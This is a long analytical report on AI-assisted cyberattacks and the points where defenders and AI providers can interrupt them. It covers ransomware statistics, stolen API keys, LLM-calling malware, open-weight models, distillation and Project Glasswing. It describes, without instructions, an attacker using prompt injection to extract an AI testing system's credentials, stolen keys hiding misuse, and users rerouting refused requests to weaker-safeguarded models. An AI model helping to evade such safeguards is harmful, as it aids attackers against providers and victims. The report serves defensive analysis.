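The attacker's final assessment of one victim described the key systems as "well-protected", with no flaw left to exploit. This evidence comes from only one victim, and AI may have written part of the assessment, but an attacker has little reason to invent failures in private notes.

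AI let this attacker work at greater volume by producing scripts in several programming languages and plans with time estimates and expected success rates. The commands were accurate, but the attacker could not adapt when a network differed from the plan, and could not compile an exploit or repair one that failed. These limits were specific to this attacker and the AI services of early 2026. Ten months later, OpenAI's Astra models built their own tools on AISI's hardest range, so an attacker with a comparable agent might get past some of the patched servers, though a port that doesn't answer remains a much harder obstacle.

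The protections that failed at the point of entry were also the cheapest. Blocking outside access to the management page or requiring a second factor would have broken the chain before AI could help with anything else. Amazon sells security services and recommends some of them in the same report, but most of its advice concerns settings on equipment the victims already owned.

The AI companies also had a chance to intervene. The attacker used at least two commercial services, one mainly for development and planning and another for help when stuck inside a network. In one case the attacker submitted the complete layout of a live victim's network, with working credentials, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach systems they had failed to access. That request was strong evidence of an attack. AWS doesn't name the services or say whether either one refused. Because the attacker split the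 work between two companies, each could see less of the attack.

Amazon shared its findings with partners and published just two internet addresses as indicators.

Nobody can compute interruption rates from this campaign. Some of the 600 compromised firewalls belong to the same organisation, and AWS doesn't say how many firewalls the attacker tried and failed to access or how many organisations the attacker explored further.

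### Moving on to a softer victim

When the attacker met a well-defended network, the response was to leave and try another, whereas the spies of the 2011 kill chain kept returning to the same company. A protection can therefore work perfectly for its owner and do little for everyone else. How much it does depends on what limits the attacker. Suppose a gang has $H$ working hours, needs $s$ hours to rob a weak firm, and wastes $h$ hours on a hardened firm before giving up. If a share $q$ of firms is hardened and the gang picks at random, it tries $q/(1-q)$ hardened firms for each weak one, so

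$$\text{victims} = \frac{H}{s + h\,\dfrac{q}{1-q}}$$

until it runs out of weak firms. In an invented example, the gang has 1,000 hours, faces 400 firms, and needs ten hours per robbery and one hour per failure. With no firm hardened, it robs 100. If half the firms harden, it robs 91. The hardened firms are safe, the total has fallen by 9%, and the risk to each remaining weak firm has risen from 25% to 45%.

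Now give the gang AI agents that do everything five times as fast.

| Gang (all figures invented) | Victims, no firm hardened | Victims, half hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | 100 | 91 |
| Uses AI agents | 400 | 200 |

The agents make matters much worse overall, but as attacks become more automated, displacement from victim to victim should matter less. A gang without time to attack every weak firm replaces each one that hardens with another. If the gang can reach every weak firm, it has no replacements left, so each firm that hardens means one fewer victim, provided the attackers can't get into the hardened firms as well.

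In the FortiGate campaign, the attacker could probably replace some blocked victims but not others. Software tried the passwords, so a refused login wasted almost none of the attacker's effort, and if the search covered most of the exposed devices, few others were left to try. Exploring the networks took a person's attention, so at that stage the attacker could drop a hard victim and move to an easy one.

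Other campaigns are closer to the fully automated case. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) describes an attacker who used hundreds of AI agents against servers that manage office printing. The campaign compromised at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds and reached 395 in all. GuidePoint, the security firm whose report the article summarises, concludes that the effort an attack takes no longer protects small organisations, and expects them to suffer losses more often.

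Evidence that attackers have already shifted to smaller victims is mixed. Coveware, a company that handles extortion cases, reports in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) that its median client had 750 employees in the second quarter of 2026, 50% more than in the first. But a single quarter's data can't settle the question, and very small firms may never hire such a company.

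### How many attacks stop before encryption

Ransomware has the best stage-by-stage record of any attack type, partly because the attackers have to announce themselves to get paid. The largest recent survey is *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), from the British security company Sophos. The research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 2,158 organisations for it between January and March. All had 100 to 5,000 employees and had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year.

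The victims stopped 41% of the attacks before the attackers could encrypt files or demand money. In 56% the attackers encrypted data, and in 2% they threatened to publish data without encrypting it. Of the organisations whose data was encrypted, 48% paid the ransom.

| Stage | Attacks that reach it | Attacks that stop there | Interruption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to encryption or extortion | 1,000 | 410 | 41% |
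| From encryption to payment | 560 | 291 | 52% |

The attacker gets paid after encryption in about 269 cases, since $0.56 \times 0.48 \approx 0.27$. The table leaves out the 20 attacks that involved only a threat, and about ten more because of rounding. The higher interruption rate comes at the end, when the victim refuses to pay, but by then the attacker has already done the damage.

The 41% covers several stages of the kill chain, from exploitation to lateral movement, and Sophos doesn't divide it further. It also includes only attacks that victims knew about and remembered as ransomware. If a firewall had rejected the FortiGate attacker's passwords, the failed attempt would not have appeared in the survey. Suppose that for every 1,000 remembered attacks, a login check or mail filter blocked another 1,000 that nobody noticed. The true rate would then be 1,410 in 2,000, or about 71%. Since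 nobody knows how many attacks fail unnoticed, 41% is better read as the rate for intrusions serious enough to recognise.

The survey's definition of an attack is also loose enough to include minor incidents. Sophos asked 5,000 organisations whether ransomware had hit them, and if the 2,158 are those that said yes, the share is 43%. A share that high suggests that some respondents counted such incidents, which would inflate the share of attacks that victims stopped. The respondents were also describing defences they ran themselves.

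Organisations with 3,001 to 5,000 employees stopped 46% of attacks before encryption or extortion, compared with 34% for those with 100 to 250 employees. Attackers who shift to smaller victims therefore face defenders who fail more often. The survey leaves out firms with fewer than 100 employees, which probably do even worse.

Detecting an attack early doesn't guarantee stopping it. In a Sophos survey, the firewall detected the attack before the ransomware ran in 61% of cases, but the attackers still encrypted data in half of those. When the firewall detected the attack late or not at all, they encrypted data in 66% of cases. Even if early detection caused the whole difference, extending it to every victim would only lower the encryption rate from 56% to 50%. Sophos sells firewalls, yet its survey suggests that a firewall alone has a fairly modest effect.

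### Three days inside the network

*Dwell time* is how long an intruder is in a network before the victim finds out. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Google's Mandiant gives a median of 14 days for the intrusions the company investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to long espionage cases and to North Koreans who get remote jobs under false identities.

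Criminals are quicker, with a median dwell time of three days in the 661 cases that Sophos' response teams handled between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026). The median was five days for organisations that called for help after an incident and two for customers whose networks Sophos was already monitoring. IBM's figure of 247 days, reported in ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), is not directly comparable because it is a mean and includes the time needed to contain the breach.

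The gap between five days and two may not measure the benefit of monitoring. SC Media's *MDR vs IR* reports that ransomware made up 65% of emergency cases and 29% of cases among monitored customers in Sophos' 2024 data. Monitoring may have stopped intruders before they could deploy ransomware, but an organisation is also much more likely to call for help when it finds its files encrypted than when it finds a suspicious login. Estimating interruption rates from emergency calls therefore means mostly counting attacks that succeeded.

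In Sophos' cases, intruders first tried to reach Active Directory, the system that manages logins in a Windows network, a median of 3.4 hours after getting in. They copied data out after about 79 hours, less than two hours before the victim detected the attack. Defenders could still have prevented the theft during the roughly three days in between, when intruders were often already trying to take over the most powerful accounts.

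Defenders had a good chance to see the intruder in that interval. Coveware observed lateral movement in 76% of its cases from the second quarter of 2026, a remote control channel in 69% and exploration of the network in 52%. Few of the accounts that Anthropic banned had used Claude for lateral movement. The AI company rarely sees this stage, but it is common at the target, so the target is the better place to watch for it. Coveware's percentages don't show how often defenders stop intruders, because its clients were all facing extortion and the cases in which somebody caught the intruder during lateral movement are missing.

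In Mandiant's ransomware investigations, 44% of victims learned of the intrusion from the attackers, 41% from their own staff, and 15% from an outsider such as the police. Sophos' respondents also stopped 41% of attacks, but the two figures measure different things, since staff can find an intruder too late to prevent encryption.

Intruders also timed their attacks, launching 88% of ransomware in Sophos' cases outside working hours. Chance alone would put 70% there, because working hours cover 50 of the 168 hours in a week. Per hour, attackers were about three times as likely to launch ransomware outside working hours as during them.

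Defenders have less time to act on a warning at the moment of entry than they used to. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to others. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time to this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, and that 30% of ransomware intrusions began with an earlier compromise, twice the share in 2024. Nobody can investigate an alert in 22 seconds, but a team that treats a minor infection as urgent can still use the days that follow to respond.

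Defenders may have less time in future, because nearly all these figures describe attacks run by people. Sophos' responders confirmed only one use of generative AI that year, a deepfake video that the target promptly reported. IBM, however, attributes one in four breaches to attackers using AI. Sophos explains part of the disagreement by noting that some deepfakes can be identified, but it is almost impossible to prove that AI wrote an email. Still, Mandiant agrees with Sophos that AI did not directly cause the breaches of 2025. If agents do three days of work in the five hours that GPT-6.2 Astra needed for its fastest run, security teams will have far fewer chances to interrupt an attack.

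### Coverage on paper and in practice

Makers of detection software often advertise how much of ATT&CK their products cover. A technique usually counts as covered if the product has at least one rule labelled with it. That rule may detect only some ways of carrying out the technique, and it does nothing on machines without the software.

Sophos' response cases show how large the second problem is. In 29% of them, some of the victim's systems had no protection. Missing logs were the second most common finding, and retention problems had doubled in a year, mainly because some firewalls keep their records for only seven days or even 24 hours. Some machines can't run detection software at all, and Mandiant points to firewalls and hypervisors as examples. A hypervisor runs many virtual computers on one physical machine, so an intruder there can encrypt all of them at once without touching anything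 the detection software monitors. The FortiGate attacker began on a firewall, where detection software normally can't run.

A detection rule that works may still be of little use when administrators routinely use the same technique. In 66% of Sophos' cases, intruders used Windows' built-in remote desktop feature to move around inside victims' networks. To pick out the intruder's connections, defenders need to know who normally connects to what.

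A product that covers most techniques can still let many intruders escape, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose the product has a suitable rule for 80% of techniques, runs on 90% of machines, has usable logs 80% of the time, and raises alerts that staff act on in time half the time. Staff would then respond in time to about 29% of the techniques an intruder uses. If each technique were an independent chance of getting caught, an intruder who used ten would escape only about 3% of the time. But if one intruder in four works entirely from machines without the product, at least 25% escape, however many rules the maker adds.

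Multi-factor login has the same gap. In Sophos' survey, 97% of the organisations where the attack began with stolen credentials had some form of multi-factor login. In the response cases, it was missing 59% of the time. Both figures can be true if organisations install it widely but leave out the login that the attacker finds. The survey gives no comparable figure for organisations that escaped attack, so the 97% doesn't show that multi-factor login is useless.

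Poor records also distort the statistics on data theft. In the survey, attackers stole data in 29% of the attacks that ended in encryption. Sophos' responders confirmed theft in about half of their ransomware cases, and Coveware saw it in 76% of its cases. Responders see worse incidents, which explains some of the difference. But a victim without firewall logs often can't tell whether data left the network, and may tell a surveyor that none did.

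### Backups, payment and the number of victims

Backups are the last technical safeguard, and they still work after the attacker has reached the final stage of the chain. In Sophos' survey, 66% of the organisations with encrypted data restored at least some of it from backups, up from 54% a year earlier. Since 48% paid and only 2% got nothing back, at least 16% must have used both methods, and at most half recovered from backups without paying.

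Attackers have responded by targeting backups. Mandiant reports that ransomware groups now systematically delete them and attack the systems that manage logins and virtual machines. The FortiGate attacker prepared in the same way. A backup helps only if an intruder can't use stolen credentials to delete or alter it, which is why Mandiant recommends keeping copies offline or in a form that nobody can alter.

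Other groups avoid the problem by not encrypting anything. The Silent Ransom Group calls senior lawyers while posing as technical support, or sends someone to the office, and copies files from the victim's computer. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) warns law partners that they and their laptops are the entire attack chain. Protections against lateral movement and encryption don't affect this group. Backups don't help either, because the victim still has the files.

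Victims, however, pay less often for a promise to keep stolen data private than for a decryption key. In *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026), Coveware estimates that nearly 25% of victims paid in an early mass theft campaign in 2021. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* reports that the rate for theft without encryption was 19% in the third quarter of 2025. It was 15% in the second quarter of 2026 and rose slightly in the following quarter. Leaked chats of the Silent Ransom Group named several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret, which gives others another reason to refuse. Coveware expects some groups to return to simpler attacks that pay more predictably.

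Estimates of how often victims pay differ widely, mostly because they cover different victims. Insurance Journal (2026) gives Verizon's figures, and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives those of Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments.

| Source | Victims counted | Share who paid | Typical payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos | Surveyed organisations with encrypted data | 48% | $769,000 (median) |
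| Verizon, in Insurance Journal | Ransomware breaches, November 2024 to October 2025 | Just over 30% | $139,875 (median) |
| Chainalysis, in Computing | Attacks in 2025 | 28.8% | Nearly $60,000 (median) |
| Coveware, in Help Net Security | Clients, third quarter of 2025 | 23% | – |
| GuidePoint, in Hinton | 29 negotiations, third quarter of 2026 | Just under 21% | $321,000 (average) |

Sophos' 48% falls to the 27% calculated above when counted over all attacks, including those the victim stopped, which puts it close to Verizon's and Chainalysis' figures. The 27% also agrees with the response firms' figures, but that agreement means less because most of their clients are past the point where the attack could have been stopped. GuidePoint's share represents about six clients, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 40%. Coveware's clients are organisations that sought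 professional help, and its owner, Veeam, sells backup software and therefore benefits when victims restore their files instead of paying.

Payment amounts are even less stable. The median among Coveware's clients fell to $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026 and rose to $400,000 in the third, while the average rose and then fell. A few large payments can cause such swings even if the criminals' methods don't change.

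Refusing to pay hasn't reduced the number of attacks so far, though it should also protect other firms by making ransomware less profitable. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that ransomware groups named a record 2,830 victims on their websites in the third quarter of 2026. GuidePoint counted 2,760 for the same quarter, up 75% in a year. Both counts are rough because victims don't confirm the claims, groups often leave out those who pay, and one group published a batch of apparently old cases in July.

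Victims paid about $820 million in 2025, only 8% less than the year before, while claimed attacks rose by about half, according to *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026). Over the same period, the share of victims who paid fell from 63.8% to 28.8%, according to Chainalysis. If that rate applies to the claimed attacks, the number of payments fell by about a third ($1.5 \times 28.8 / 63.8 \approx 0.68$) and the average payment rose by roughly 36%. The rate seems to have fallen too steeply for victims' choices alone to explain it, and false or recycled claims may have inflated the number of attacks.

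Police action can push attackers from one gang to another, much as a good firewall can push them to a different victim. The ransomware group LockBit has never recovered from a 2024 police operation and posted fewer victims in each quarter of 2026. But its former partners could join rival groups, and the number of active groups rose from 91 to 117 between the second and third quarters. The ten largest groups now account for 49% of named victims, down from 71% at the start of the year.

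Refusing to pay a ransom doesn't by itself reduce victims' own losses. In Sophos' survey, recovery cost an average of $1.7 million, excluding any ransom, up 11% in a year, while the median stayed at $375,000. Both figures include organisations that stopped the attack before encryption.

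## Stolen API keys and open-weight models as limits on access control

The FortiGate attacker used two commercial AI services, and either company could have refused to help. A provider has less control over an attacker who uses a stolen account, and none over one who runs an open-weight model on a private machine. Most of the evidence on stolen accounts comes from the September 2026 report in which Anthropic also described GTG-20006.

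### A month on other people's keys

An API key is a string of characters that a customer's software sends with every request so that the provider knows which account to charge. Anyone who copies the string can use the account. Developers accidentally leave keys in published code, phone apps and chatbots, and intruders find more on victims' servers.

In the spring of 2026 a French-speaking activist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, used Claude against European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys. The activist switched between them, which mixed the attack with the owners' ordinary requests. Anthropic tracked 42 targets, and the activist broke into at least 14 of them and copied 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, including records of party donors and members. The activist then published a service that let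 anyone search by name for people affiliated with the targeted movement.

Criminals also stole AI keys during their break-ins. They used one key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and continued an attack on a nonprofit. Anthropic suspects that several of them belong to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data in bulk and demands money not to publish it.

The third case involves GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously robbed hotel booking and financial technology companies. The attacker used prompt injection to make an AI company's automated testing system reveal its credentials, including keys for several AI providers, then immediately switched to those keys and attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The attacker tried more than a dozen routes,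 and all failed.

Anthropic doesn't explain the failure, but a likely reason is that a stolen key gives access only to the models its owner could use. Many customers hold keys to the models on general sale, so a thief can expect to find one. Few people have access to an unreleased model, so there are few keys to steal. Anthropic's two most capable model families, Fable and Mythos, appear in only one of its misuse cases, a copying campaign. Their safeguards may have prevented other misuse, or the company's detectors may have missed it.

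### What the thief gets

According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen API key, use it to run an attack at the owner's expense, and hide, because the provider's records show the owner's account.

Attackers who hide behind stolen keys weaken access control more than other safeguards, because identity checks and bans act on the account holder, who is honest. The earlier example in which identity checks helped a provider find attackers assumed that no attacker had a verified account. If 13 of the 65 attackers who asked for help with lateral movement had held keys stolen from verified customers, the check would have hidden those 13 among thousands of honest testers. A provider that exempts verified customers from some of its blocks therefore has good reason to tie the exemption to something harder to copy than a key.

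Brokers also sell stolen keys to fraudulent resellers, who offer cheap access to leading models and replace each key as it stops working. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, sold what it claimed was discounted access to Claude but passed customers' requests to a different model. It also used its software to steal customers' Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers.

The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes Xanthorox, a toolkit that its sellers advertised as a private, self-hosted AI for writing malware. It actually ran on commercial models, including Google's Gemini, and Google disabled the accounts behind it. Google's analysts concluded that criminals struggle to build their own models and rely on mature ones.

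Attackers don't always need to steal API keys. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that groups linked to China had tried out software that registers AI accounts automatically and had pooled accounts from several providers, so a ban on one account disrupts them very little. Pooling also makes attackers harder to count. One account that Anthropic investigated served more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller, so a banned account may represent many separate users or just one of several accounts used by a single group.

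### Which controls still work

A provider that judges requests by what they do can still catch someone using a stolen key. This is easier than with a new account, because the provider can compare the requests with the owner's past use. If a key has been used to answer shoppers' questions for a year, sudden requests about other companies' servers are easy to spot. The contrast is weaker if the owner is a software company, and weaker still if the thief spreads the work over many keys. Google's analysts suggest that providers also look at network data, which can reveal that requests come through a relay service.

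Once the provider is sure, banning the account would punish the victim. It can cancel the one key and warn the owner instead.

Owners can also limit the damage by replacing keys often. If a thief finds $r$ working keys a day at random moments, and each one works for $L$ more days on average, the thief holds $r \times L$ working keys on average and has none a fraction $e^{-rL}$ of the time. When owners replace their keys every 30 days, a found key works for about 15 more days on average, so a thief who finds one a day has about 15 at a time and is practically never without one. The same thief would have no working key about 61% of the time if owners replaced their keys daily, and 98% of the time if they replaced them hourly.

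The calculation assumes that the owner has closed the leak. In one scheme Anthropic describes, malware stayed on the victim's computer and sent the criminals each new login when the victim replaced the old one.

Spending limits work well against resellers and other heavy users but less well against a single intrusion. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for breaking into AISI's hardest test network was $168, and a software company that set its daily limit below that would often interrupt its own staff.

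All of these measures depend on the key's owner as much as on the provider. Anthropic says the thieves in its cases took every key from customers' systems and never breached its own. It tells customers to guard AI keys as carefully as any other credential for a live system. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that Google also saw attackers stealing access to paid AI services and cloud computing in September.

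### Malware that calls a model

Some attackers write malware that prompts a model for code or commands while running on the victim's machine. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes the first examples Google found. Who can stop such a program depends on where the model runs.

| Program | Model | Where the model runs | Who can cut it off | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
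| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini | Google's servers | Google | In development |
| HONESTCUE | Gemini | Google's servers | Google | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | Gemini | Google's servers | Google, until the operator supplies a new key | Working Android backdoor |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Qwen2.5-Coder, open-weight | Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face | Russian operations against Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | Whatever AI tools the victim has installed | Depends on the tool | The victim or the tool's provider | Real attacks |
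| PromptLock | gpt-oss-20b, open-weight | A machine within the program's reach | Whoever controls that machine | Research prototype |

PROMPTFLUX, malware that Google found in June 2025, contains a hard-coded Gemini API key, which it uses to request new versions of its own code that antivirus software might miss. Its developer had switched off the function that would install them, and the program could not yet compromise a machine. Google disabled the accounts and other assets connected with it.

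The malware HONESTCUE asks Gemini for a short program that downloads a file and runs it, which plenty of legitimate software also does. Google's analysts say that someone who didn't know where the request came from would be unlikely to call it malicious. Training a model to refuse is therefore little help, but cancelling an API key stops every copy of the malware that uses it.

Needing a hosted model is a weakness for the attacker because it adds a stage to the malware's kill chain, and a single company controls that stage for all victims at once. The company can also see from the requests how many machines are infected. PROMPTSPY's developers evidently anticipated this. The program uses Gemini to read a phone's screen and decide what to tap, and its operators can send it a new Gemini key from their control server. Google can keep canceling keys, but a lasting remedy also has to target the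 control server, which the 2011 kill chain already covered in its command and control stage.

LAMEHUG, the Russian program with built-in prompts, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, is the first malware that Google saw querying a language model in live operations. It uses an open-weight model from Alibaba, but over the internet through the hosting company Hugging Face, probably with stolen credentials, which Hugging Face can cancel. Billy Leonard of Google's threat intelligence team told Axios (*AI-powered malware is here*, 2025) that the team was closely watching the program's reliance on an open model.

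QUIETVAULT steals developers' credentials, then uses the AI tools it finds on the infected computer to search for more. Because those tools run on the victim's subscription, the malware doesn't need an API key.

### Ransomware from a university

PromptLock is the only program in the table that no AI company could cut off, because it uses an open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The model writes small programs that list the victim's files, copy some of them out and encrypt them. ESET (2025), a Slovak security company, announced PromptLock in August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware. ESET had found the samples on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. It had seen no real attacks and thought PromptLock was probably a proof of concept.

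NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* explains that doctoral candidate Md Raz and his colleagues built the ransomware to show that a language model could carry out a complete attack.

The design has practical limits. SecurityWeek pointed out that the victim's system would have to run Ollama, a program for using models locally, and would need more computing power than typical machines have. ESET describes the model only as locally accessible, through an interface that returns the scripts to the infected device, so it could run on a more powerful machine elsewhere. The infected computer would then have to contact that machine, and defenders can look for the connection.

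Running the model locally removes the provider from the kill chain but leaves the other steps in place. The ransomware still has to get onto the machine, read thousands of files and encrypt them, and a good backup defeats it like any other ransomware. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026), written for the security company Palo Alto Networks, says that existing behavioural detection stops AI-written code before it runs. The company sells such detection, but Microsoft's alerts on GTG-20006's rebuilt malware work on the same principle.

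### Models nobody can switch off

Nobody can recall a model after publication or theft. Any safeguard on the weights therefore has to do its work beforehand.

In *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview for policymakers from the GPT-4 period, Clifford explains that few safeguards still work once a model's weights are released. In one study, researchers reversed the safety training of several of Meta's Llama models for under $200. Nobody can reliably monitor what people do with downloaded copies. Those models are old, but the same reasoning applies to newer ones.

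The remaining options are to keep the weights secret or to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Leaving material out is harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because a user would have to teach the model the missing knowledge. It works better for poisons than for hacking, since most of the knowledge a model needs to find a flaw in a program is also needed to write programs.

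Access to open-weight models can sometimes still be controlled. Large models need expensive hardware, so many users rent access from a hosting company, which can apply almost any safeguard that the provider of a closed model can. It can also refuse to host versions with the safety training removed. But an attacker needs only one careless host. Attackers can also rent machines and install the model themselves, in which case the rental company can see that the machines are in use but can't see the requests.

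| Safeguard | Stolen key | Open model at a hosting company | Open model on the attacker's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Finds the honest owner | Works if the host does it | None |
| Refusals and classifiers | Work as for any customer | Work if the host keeps them | Attacker can remove them |
| Cancelling access | Works until the next key | Works until the next host | None |
| Spending limit | Caps each key | Caps each customer | Attacker's hardware sets the limit |
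| Protections at the target | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

How much the last column matters depends on how good the open models are. In late 2026 the best of them, most of them Chinese, were some months behind the best closed ones. AISI estimates that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the best closed models can handle tasks roughly 2.4 times as long as open models can if the lag is six months, and about six times as long if it is a year. Either way, the gap only delays a sufficiently equipped attacker, who can probably get whatever a provider refuses to do today from an open model within the length of the lag. Defenders can use that time for patching.

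### Copying a model through its answers

The lag is partly why American AI companies object when competitors distill their models without permission. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. It is a common and legitimate method, and Google sells a service for it.

Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories of doing this to Claude through fake accounts, stolen keys and resellers. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported this as an accusation, and the attribution is based on Anthropic's own records. It gives totals for five of the seven laboratories.

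| Company | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

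How easy the campaigns were to detect depended on the traffic per account as well as the total. Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day came from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to about 860 each, and a limit per account might have caught this. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, less than an ordinary office worker might send. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to one organisation and act against all of them, and it can require proof of identity from suspicious accounts.

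According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. One customer, who Anthropic believes had links to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, but this customer used it anyway, thinking it was Moonshot's Kimi.

It is harder to establish how much the accused companies learned than how many requests they made. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the material to train three generations of its Qwen models. It also says that its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures for them. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has a commercial reason to want stricter rules. Still, few would make 151 million requests under false names if the answers were worthless.

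Anthropic argues that a copied model acquires the original's skill without its safeguards, and may gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. The copier can train its model to refuse too, which weakens the point about safeguards. But several of the accused companies publish their weights, which makes those refusals easy to remove. If distillation brings open models closer to closed ones, it also shortens the time for which a provider's refusal can delay misuse.

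Google has seen similar attempts to copy Gemini by companies and researchers around the world, including one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that its systems recognised as it happened. It saw none in 2025 by the state hacking groups it tracks. So far, it seems that AI companies copy each other's models and that attackers benefit only by using the resulting copies.

### Attackers who moved on

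The example of the email gang had to assume how many blocked attackers would find another model and how good it would be. In general, let $c$ be the share of attacks that the block covers, $d$ the share of blocked attackers who continue with another model, and $q$ how much they achieve with it, as a fraction of what they achieved before. The block then removes

$$c \times (1 - d \times q)$$

of the successful attacks.

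Direct evidence about $d$ and $q$ is scarce, and nearly all of it comes from Anthropic. The clearest case is a platform that covertly gave life scientists access to several models in countries where Anthropic offers no service. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The platform's developers had designed it to try a competitor's model when Claude refused a request. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the affected AI companies. The operator was back within days and later changed the platform to send biology requests directly to more permissive models.

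Zhipu's staff did something similar when they tried to copy Fable's hacking skills. The safeguards spoiled the results, and Anthropic saw the staff switch to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. Alibaba switched accounts instead of models, quickly moving its traffic to a second pool after Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts.

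In one case that bears on $q$, a researcher used Claude for weeks to plan experiments on bird flu, but the classifiers on the stronger models confined the work to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest models Anthropic offered. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical and substantially less than a stronger model would have given. If that is right, the block was useful even though the researcher kept working.

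Four cases are very little evidence. Anthropic chose them for being notable, so they probably leave out customers who gave up after a refusal. They involve scientists whom Anthropic doesn't accuse of meaning harm and AI companies with large staffs, and none follows a criminal from a ban to another model. The trade in stolen keys is indirect evidence that criminals still preferred the leading commercial models, which would put $q$ well below one for the open alternatives. But a stolen key is also free, so price may explain the preference as much as quality does.

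Providers could measure part of this movement by checking whether customers banned by one company sign up with another. Anthropic already shares findings with other AI companies. Even if the companies matched their records perfectly, they would miss anyone who had moved to a model running on a private machine.

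## Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing: restricting a model while software is patched

In April 2026 Anthropic started a programme to give defenders time by limiting access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which could find unknown flaws in software and write working exploits for them with almost no human help. Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software instead of selling it, so that those organisations could fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. In terms of the kill chain, the programme combined restricting access with repairing the targets' software.

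### Who got the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by the time the company announced the programme on 7 April, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an outsider crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The maintainers of both projects had fixed these flaws before the announcement.

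The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It wanted to develop safeguards that could block the most dangerous output and test them first on a less capable model. The independent developer Simon Willison supported the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

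Anthropic then loosened the restriction in steps. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) describes the first expansion in June, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that it added 150 organisations. On 9 June Anthropic released two successors, according to mythos.one, an unofficial site about the models. Fable 5 was for everyone but passed high-risk requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was for trusted partners and lifted some of those safeguards. In October, six months after the launch, Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into its Cyber Verification Program, which now has three levels of access. Security teams could then apply for access instead of waiting for an invitation.

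### Counting the repairs

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that counts the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The May figures come from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, which quotes that dashboard, and from the security firm VulnCheck.

| Step | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Average added per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
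| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 | 3 |

Claude found about 30 possible flaws for every one that maintainers fixed.

VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, drew a harsher conclusion in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 217 flaws marked fixed in Anthropic's public list of individual findings, only 15 more than in September. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) puts the number reported to maintainers but not marked fixed at 4,866.

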